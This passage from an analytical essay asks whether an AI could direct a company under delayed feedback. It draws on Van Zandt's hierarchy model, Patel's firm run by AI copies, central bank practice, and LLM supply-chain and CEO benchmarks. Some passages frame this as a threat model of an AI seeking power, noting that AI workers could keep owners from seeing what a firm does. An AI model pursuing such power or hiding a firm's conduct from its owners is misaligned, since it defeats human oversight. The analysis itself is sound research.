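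Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, brings in layers. Lower offices divide up resources among the shops below them, using more recent information than the centre has. An office at level h with n shops below it acts on information of age

L = μ(αh + log n),

where μ is the time managers need for a task and α reflects the extra steps at each level. The information keeps a fraction b^L of its value. The closer b is to 1, the more slowly the world changes. The table shows this fraction for a hierarchy in which every office has ten subordinates and α is 1.

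| Shops below the office | Slow change (b = 0.95) | Fast change (b = 0.8) | Fast change, managers ten times as quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 48% | 93% |
| 100 | 71% | 23% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 11% | 80% |

When the world changes fast, the top office's information is worth little, so the firm does better when lower offices make more of the decisions. Van Zandt finds that the best firms in such conditions are smaller and more decentralized, and that quicker managers favor larger, more centralized firms.

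The last column favours an AI director, because it could read and decide much faster than people at every level. But its rivals could also use AI, and Van Zandt notes that faster information processing makes each firm's surroundings change faster. If the market speeds up tenfold along with the managers, the figures return to those in the middle column.

The formula covers only the time spent handling information, and it assumes that a decision takes effect once the shops receive it.

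### A company of copies

In Van Zandt's model, a firm stops growing when its head office works from information so old that the office's decisions are worth less than the wages of its staff. If management cost nothing, the model would put no limit on a firm's size.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a company that comes close to this. He imagines a Google in which copies of one AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers. A human chief executive depends on filtered reports, but the central AI could absorb what every copy learns from customers, engineers and negotiations. The copies would have no private aims to pursue at the company's expense. They could also exchange internal representations directly, so there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

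If this worked, it would remove most of the obstacles to premise 4, because the lower layers would understand the plan as well as the planner does and would have no motive to flatter the planner. Patel gives only a 25% chance that companies run by human-level AI will look roughly like this.

The lack of conflicting interests depends on the AI having the aims its owners intended. Patel himself expects a worse conflict between the AI workers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know no more than they do now. That would not hinder an AI seeking power, but it would make it harder for the owners to tell what the company was doing.

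Copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. If the central AI overlooks an error when it plans, its copies may overlook it when they carry out the plan, whereas a store manager with different experience might catch it. And current agents don't gain much from teamwork. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents often failed to beat a good single agent.

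Patel accepts that internal efficiency is not enough. A company can plan efficiently for customers who don't exist, so it needs profits and losses as a slower but unbiased check. The larger it grows, the more its own measures of success may diverge from what customers want.

### Delays outside the company

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from this outer loop. In a later guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI are external, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which needed three hours of games against itself to surpass every human chess player, with self-driving cars, which had to learn from field trials on real roads and took over two decades to develop.

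An AI director would face both kinds of delay.

| Source of delay | What a faster AI could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading reports | Nearly all of it | Waiting for events to happen |
| Deciding | Nearly all of it | Approval by people, where the law requires it |
| Coordinating copies | Most of it | Combining their results |
| Construction | Design and scheduling | Deliveries, building work, hardening of concrete |
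| Medical trials | Choice of treatment, analysis | Five years, if the question is who survives for five years |
| Courts | Research and drafting | Notice periods, hearings, appeals |
| Customers' habits | Finding out what they want | Contracts that run for a year, reluctance to switch |
| Trust | Very little | The years it takes to build a record |

Institutions can be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which relies on mid-20th-century technology even though failing to modernize is enormously expensive. The obstacle is getting many organizations to change together, not inventing new technology.

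An AI could save time by running experiments side by side. Running three six-month trials at once takes six months instead of 18, but then no trial can use the results of another. The number of people an AI can experiment on is also limited. Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid increase in experiments on people and organizations for AI development.

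Simulation might avoid some of the waiting. In her conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if skills learned from games, code and other simulated tasks carried over to messier work. Narayanan replies that this would be strong evidence against a speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations of the real world. He adds that the consequences of mistakes matter as well as data, since errors that are tolerable when an AI writes a research report may be unacceptable when it spends a customer's money.

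Narayanan also doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed skill that an AI could acquire, because success means having an edge over competitors. If everyone has the same AI, it gives nobody an edge. Cotra accepts this but thinks human chief executives might then have to let AI make their decisions to keep up. An AI could then come to direct many companies without outplanning anyone.

Patel and his critics mostly describe different delays. His company would shorten those inside an organization, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns those outside it. Their argument is strongest for changes that need whole industries to cooperate, and weaker for an AI that can choose its own projects. Cotra points out that the most cautious users determine how long AI takes to reach every job, but that the first harmful uses would not have to wait for them. An AI could likewise choose software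 or online trading, where results arrive in seconds or days, over hospitals and power stations. It would then be limited to the kinds of power those businesses can provide.

### Central banks

Central banks have long experience of replanning under a delay they cannot shorten. Committees at the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve each normally meet eight times a year to set a short-term interest rate. Higher rates slow inflation by discouraging borrowing and spending, but most of this effect takes a year or two to appear.

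The Federal Reserve also has a fast layer. Its trading desk in New York keeps the overnight rate within the range the committee has chosen. When the rate jumped above that range on the morning of 17 September 2019, the desk lent banks more than $50 billion. The desk has a narrow task and can see within hours whether it is succeeding, but the Fed has no comparable way to control inflation.

To deal with the longer delay, many central banks use forecast targeting, which the economist Lars Svensson analysed in the 1990s. The committee sets interest rates so that its forecast of inflation, usually for about two years ahead, equals its target. It decides again at each meeting, using the latest data.

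Suppose the target is 2%, inflation is 3%, and the two-year forecast is also 3% if interest rates stay the same. If raising the interest rate by one percentage point lowers inflation by half a point after two years, the committee should raise it by two points. At the next meeting, inflation will still be about 3%, but the forecast will be 2% because it includes the effect of the earlier rise, so a committee that targets the forecast will leave the rate alone. If it looked only at current inflation, it would raise the rate again and overshoot, like the boat steered on old information.

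The results were good. British inflation averaged about 2% from 1997, when the Bank of England gained the power to set interest rates, until 2019. This can't all be credited to the method, since inflation was also low in many countries that did not use it.

In December 2020 the typical Federal Reserve policymaker expected inflation of 1.8% in 2021, but it exceeded 5%. The Bank of England first raised its rate in December 2021, when inflation had already passed 5%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then pushed up energy prices, and British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. Meeting every day would not have helped much while the forecasts were wrong, and an earlier rate rise would still have taken a year or more to have its full effect.

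British inflation was back at 2% by May 2024. The public gave central banks some help, because people who expect inflation to return to its target demand smaller pay rises, which keeps the banks' errors from growing. A central bank also cannot run out of its own currency. A company that misjudged its market as badly for two years might go bankrupt before its next plan had time to work.

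## Experiments on decisions with delayed feedback

Researchers can rerun a simulated company as often as they like, which they can't do with a real episode such as the inflation of 2021 to see how a different central bank committee would have handled it. In several recent experiments, language models ran either the separate companies in a supply chain or a whole firm. The results bear on premise 4, that an organization can supply an AI's fast layers, and premise 5, that feedback arrives soon enough.

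### The beer game

Business schools have long used the beer game, which dates from the 1960s, to teach how delays disrupt a supply chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain or, at the factory, how many to brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. A shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what drinkers are buying.

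In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. Demand changes only once, but the orders that reach the factory usually swing far more. This growth in order swings up a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

A single shop is enough to show one of its causes. Suppose the shop normally sells 4 cases a week, wants 12 in stock and receives each order three weeks after placing it. In week 1 it sells 12 cases instead of 4. At the end of each week it orders 4 cases, plus any shortfall from 12 or minus any surplus. The last column shows the orders of a shop that also allows for the extra cases already on the way.

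| Week | Stock | Order | Order if the shop counts cases on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 28 | 0 | 4 |

The first shop mistakenly orders the missing eight cases three times, because its shelves look just as empty in weeks 2 and 3 as in week 1. Its stock climbs to 28 cases, it orders nothing for six weeks, and then it runs short again. The wholesaler sees three weeks of triple orders followed by a long gap, although the shop's customers had only one busy week.

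John Sterman of MIT showed in 1989 that real players behave much like the first shop. He fitted their decisions with a simple rule, and Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, give his average estimates. With these, the rule is

order = expected sales + 0.26 × (17 − stock − 0.34 × cases on the way).

The 0.34 means players counted only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. In Sterman's experiment, the teams' costs averaged about ten times the lowest possible with a rule of this kind. Joo and colleagues ran the fitted rule in a simulated chain with random demand, where it cost 1,336 per game, compared with 594 for a rule that counts every case on the way.

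Players know about the delay from the rules of the game, and they could allow for it by keeping a written list of past orders. The error Sterman found is therefore one of judgement, and it does harm only when there is a delay.

### Four copies of one model

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four positions in the beer game to copies of the same language model. They ran each setup 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in teams.

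In the best setup, the agents' average cost over 20 weeks was 652, 80% below the students' average of 3,207. This setup used Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model (one of the paper's tables calls it Qwen2.5 3B), with a cap on spending and up-to-date figures on what customers were buying.

The students' average is easy to beat because four of the eleven teams did very badly. GPT-5 mini without any help had an average cost of 2,142, which was better than the average team but worse than the median team's 1,735. The best Qwen setup did slightly better on average than the best team, whose cost was 696.

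Averages also hide a lot of variation. The table shows results from a 25-week version of the game, in which customers bought the same amounts every time.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest of 30 games | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
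| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

With Qwen, the retailer's order in a given week hardly differed from one game to the next. The wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought four cases every week, so the agents themselves caused it.

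A simplified model in the paper explains how small inconsistencies build up. Each company wants its stock and incoming orders to equal θ times its sales forecast, and each week it moves the forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the latest order it received. Variance that reaches a company from below then grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ),

and the company adds some variance of its own. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If each company's target varies at random with a variance of 1, the variance of orders is at least 2 at the retailer, 7 at the wholesaler, 21 at the distributor and 56 at the factory.

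A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order, but neither made the games noticeably more alike. They suggest that the agents had no stable policy for managing stock, so extra samples could repeat the same errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring beer already on the way.

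Three other measures did help. The first, a cap on spending, kept an agent that had run out of beer from placing an enormous order. In the 20-week game it lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen. The 25-week version of the cap was twice the total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance but a real firm would have to guess.

The second was to tell every agent what customers were buying that week. Costs fell by 18%, 25% and 7% for the same three models. A five-week history with an analysis of how much demand varied helped an older model, GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. Data on beer already on the way, which Sterman's players neglected, helped little and often made the swings larger.

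Training had the largest effect on Qwen. The researchers simulated groups of games with random demand and adjusted the model to favour decisions that led to lower costs than the same position had in the group's other games. All four positions shared one model, which learned from all their experience. When they trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

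Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared objective. But their most successful shared model also learned from each position's own costs, so the benefit may have come mainly from having one model learn all four jobs. If so, the result slightly supports Patel's idea of a company run by copies of one AI. The untrained agents were copies too, though, and they disrupted one another even though they had no private interests.

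### The same game twice

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) describes a smaller pilot study that shows how misleading the results of a few games can be. Three small models each ran a four-company supply chain for 12 periods, with or without a fire that stopped the supplier's production. All three amplified the swings in customer demand, and the variance of orders at the top of the chain was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand.

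Much of this came from ordering in batches. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39–60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although ordering often cost nothing extra. A rule of ordering whatever the customer had just ordered produced almost no amplification when there was no fire.

Amar then repeated the games with the same customer demand. In one game with GPT-6 Luna and a fire, the variance at the supplier was 8 times that of customer demand the first time and 134 times in the repeat. The fire seemed to hardly affect the factory's swings in the first set of games, but it seemed to make them about six times as large in the second.

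In the first round, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed for technical reasons, and the software recorded each failure as a decision to order zero. Amar corrected this, but repeats of the GPT-6 Luna games with a fire still differed widely, and none of those games had a failed call.

### Typhoon warnings

An early signal can make up for a delay, and in November 2026 Joo and colleagues tested whether newer models could use one. In their version of the beer game, a port lies between the factory and an importer, and a typhoon may close it for three days from day 17. On day 11 every company receives a warning of a 50% chance of closure. An update on day 15 raises this to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so only those the importer places on days 11 and 12 can get through before a closure.

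A closure holds up about 12 units, so the expected shortage under the first warning is 6. The best simple response was for only the importer to raise its target stock, by half the expected shortage. Over 1,000 simulated demand patterns, this cut costs by 6.3 per game, about a ninth of the typhoon's expected cost to a well-run chain. When every company raised its target stock, costs rose at every size of increase tested, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before the importer needed it.

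The table compares four models with two fixed rules on ten demand patterns. The second column assumes no typhoon damage and no warning.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Effect of the warning on expected cost | Share of orders on the way that it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that counts everything on the way | 593 | −8 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 | 47–80% |
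| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 | 27% at most |
| Sterman's fitted rule | 1,284 | −6 | 34% |

The warning raised average costs for all four models, although the increases for the two GPT models are small enough to be due to chance. Sol, Opus and Sonnet ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a chain whose importer covered the full expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. False alarms account for only part of the increase in costs, because even in the games where the port did close, the warning did not lower the average cost for any model.

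Sonnet's ordering also contributed to its losses. While the port was shut, Sonnet's importer ordered about two units a day more than usual, although nothing could arrive until the port reopened. At the retailer and the factory, Sonnet ordered more when more stock was on its way, although a company should order less in that situation.

In normal weather, however, the orders of all four models varied less than customer demand at every company in the chain. The extra costs of Opus and Sonnet came mainly from holding too much stock. These models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at a higher setting.

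### A company run for 500 days

The agents in a beer game make one kind of decision, whereas *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a single model in charge of a whole software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. Each week the model can change prices, advertising, product development, server capacity and much else, and it can write programs to analyse the company's records. The score is the cash left on day 500.

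Feedback is slow and incomplete. Customers pay monthly, and research projects take days or weeks to finish. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, which later reduces the number of new customers. The model can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from sales, cancellations and social media posts.

Each of 16 models had three attempts. Three models ended their best attempt with more money than they started with: $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol went bankrupt in its other two attempts, at around day 190. Fable and Opus each went bankrupt once. Four weaker models went bankrupt in all three attempts.

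A fixed rule with no language model ended with $15.8 million. It never changes prices. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for one group of customers and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It adjusts only a few settings in response to feedback. Each week it moves server capacity by at most one step, aiming for 80% use. It also raises support spending in line with the number of subscribers and halts optional spending if cash falls to $100,000.

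A rule that makes no forecasts beat every model that did, but this supports the brittleness critique less than it first appears to. Chen and colleagues chose the rule by running 24 versions of it for the full 500 days, in the same simulated market that the models faced, and keeping the best. The rule also advertises through the channel that the simulator's settings list as most effective, which the models had to discover. Chen and colleagues had therefore looked ahead for the rule, as Brooks's programmer did for the robot arm that slides a peg into its hole, while the models had to look for a strategy during the run in which their mistakes counted.

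All the runs also used the same random seed, so every model faced much the same sequence of random events. The ranking of the top models means little, because each model had three attempts and Amar's example shows how much identical games can differ. It is safer to conclude that none of them could run the company reliably.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could earn at most about $2.2 billion, far more than even the rule's result. This estimate is too loose to be a useful standard because it assumes that the company reaches customers in all 26 groups and starts every research project on the first day, without accounting for how it would pay for this with $1 million.

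Two further tests help show why the task is hard. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the company without competitors and did much better. Competitors normally launch improvements that raise customers' expectations, and they copy some of the company's progress. Removing them leaves the delays the same but makes the market change more slowly. The result fits premise 5, which is about the length of the delay relative to the speed of change, though a company without competitors also has less to do.

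In the second test, the models were told they had only 50 days, and none finished with more than its starting cash. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models also struggle to coordinate decisions towards a short-term goal. But the test does not remove delay, because early spending may pay off only after day 50. Fable's best full-length run was down to about $626,000 on day 30 but later grew to $12.6 million. It is also unclear whether any strategy could make a profit in 50 days. Even so, a model told it had so little time should at least have spent cautiously, so large losses would point to poor judgement.

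Some mistakes had little to do with delay. Each group of customers responds best to one advertising channel, and a model can work out which one from the company's records. A model that chose channels at random would put 20% of its spending into the best one. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in a smaller share than that, while Fable and Opus 4.8 put in a larger one. The same three models also made much larger errors when asked to predict the company's cash four weeks ahead.

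The scoring rule encourages behaviour that would be disastrous in a real firm. Only cash counts on day 500, so customers and a good product are worth nothing at the end. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through and Sol gradually lost all of its own by day 420, yet both finished in the top three. An AI that wanted lasting influence would need the company to survive.

Results also depend on the software around the model. Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they ran the company through standard programming tools (Claude Code and Codex, respectively) than through Chen and colleagues' simple software. Both models also took fewer actions per simulated day with the programming tools.

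### Eight companies in one market

The competitors in CEO-Bench follow a program, but in *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) they are other AI chief executives. Eight companies start with equal resources, including $500,000 in cash, and sell similar products to the same customers for 500 days. They set their policies once a week. New stock takes 5–10 days to arrive, new capacity takes 21–49 days, and typical research projects take 45–150 days.

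Each model ran a company 24 times, across three random seeds and eight sets of rivals. Its score was the gain in cash and stock since the start. GPT-6 Astra averaged a gain of $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A fixed rule lost $47,000 on average, and the other five models lost more. When Yan and colleagues repeated the games for one seed, Astra and Sol made a profit on average each time, but Qwen's small profit sometimes became a loss.

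Sol therefore beat the fixed rule here, although it had lost to one in CEO-Bench. One likely reason is that this rule was less closely fitted to its test. Yan and colleagues chose it in a separate search without language models, using markets with nine companies, while the test had eight. The rule also couldn't respond when its rivals changed their behaviour.

The successful models seem to have relied more on correcting mistakes than on elaborate foresight. Astra kept cutting back stock and unused capacity. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity, then scaled down as demand weakened. Qwen set explicit conditions for reversing changes to its prices and budgets. Yan and colleagues suggest that these patterns may explain the profits, but they have not tested this.

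A company can profit with or without harming its rivals, so a model's average profit is weak evidence of whether it is gaining power over them. When Astra replaced the rule, the other seven companies' total profit rose by $350,000, apparently because they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. When Sol replaced it, their total profit fell by $221,000, and Sol took more of the customers.

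Astra's gain was 23% of the company's starting value in just under 17 months, a respectable return. No human executives played either company game, so the results can't show whether Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive would beat a human one with AI advisers.

### Delay or poor judgement?

The delay itself causes some of the costs in these games, and no decision-maker could avoid them. In the typhoon experiment, customers buy from 0 to 8 units each day, with each number equally likely. An order takes four days to arrive, and total sales over those four days have a standard deviation of 5.2 units. As in the boat example with a = 1, four times the delay would only double this uncertainty.

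The rule that counts everything on the way is subject to the same uncertainty as the models, so its cost of 593 includes whatever cost that uncertainty makes unavoidable. It may also include avoidable cost, since nobody has shown that the rule is optimal. Terra's cost was within 4% of the rule's in normal weather and Sonnet's was 77% higher than the rule's, a difference that must be due to their decisions.

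The beer game results support the same conclusion. Qwen's four agents benefited more from learning how to act under delay than from receiving one important figure sooner. Telling them directly what customers were buying lowered costs by 7%. This removed much of the delay in that information, which otherwise reaches the factory only through three other companies' orders. Training lowered costs by 40% with every delay left in place, although the two figures come from games of different lengths.

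This kind of training needs many repetitions of a game whose rules stay the same. A firm may be able to simulate its warehouse well enough, but probably not a new market or an election. An AI director might therefore have well-trained fast layers for routine work but still have to plan with an untested policy.

The two company simulations do not allow a similar separation. GPT-5.5, for example, built up $6.6 million in one CEO-Bench run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. It might have misread its customers, or the warning signs might have come too late. A direct test would run the same models with shorter and longer delays, but none of these studies reports one. Yan and colleagues list delay length among the conditions they have not varied.

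### What the simulations leave out

Both company simulations test premise 4 under easy conditions. Between weekly decisions, the software applies the current prices, restocks the warehouse or serves customers exactly as the model specified. No employee misunderstands an instruction, hides a bad result or refuses to take part. The records may be incomplete, but nobody has falsified them. A model that cannot run a simulated company would probably find a real one harder, but success in the simulation would not show that it could manage people.

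In the supply-chain experiments, by contrast, the agents work like separate members of an organization, each with its own limited information, but nobody directs them. Long and colleagues added a central agent that could see the whole chain, but it only passed on information. None of the studies combines an AI planner with human staff who act on their own initiative, the arrangement premise 4 describes.

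The simulated market also pauses while the models decide. In CEO-Bench, a model can take any number of actions within a simulated week. CEO Arena gives each company up to 60 minutes per turn and advances the market only after every company's turn has ended. A model that runs out of time loses any unconfirmed changes, and its old policy continues. But a model that finishes early cannot act before its rivals, although a faster competitor in a real market could.

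Chen and colleagues reduced the quality of a product to a number, because they had no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for new features. They also left out security, legal compliance and raising money. CEO Arena has no outside finance, labour market or regulators, and its companies cannot talk to one another. Some of these could help a real director, for instance by letting them borrow to survive a bad year, while others would slow them down. The longest typical delay in CEO Arena is the 150 days of a research project, whereas a power station or a medical trial can take years.
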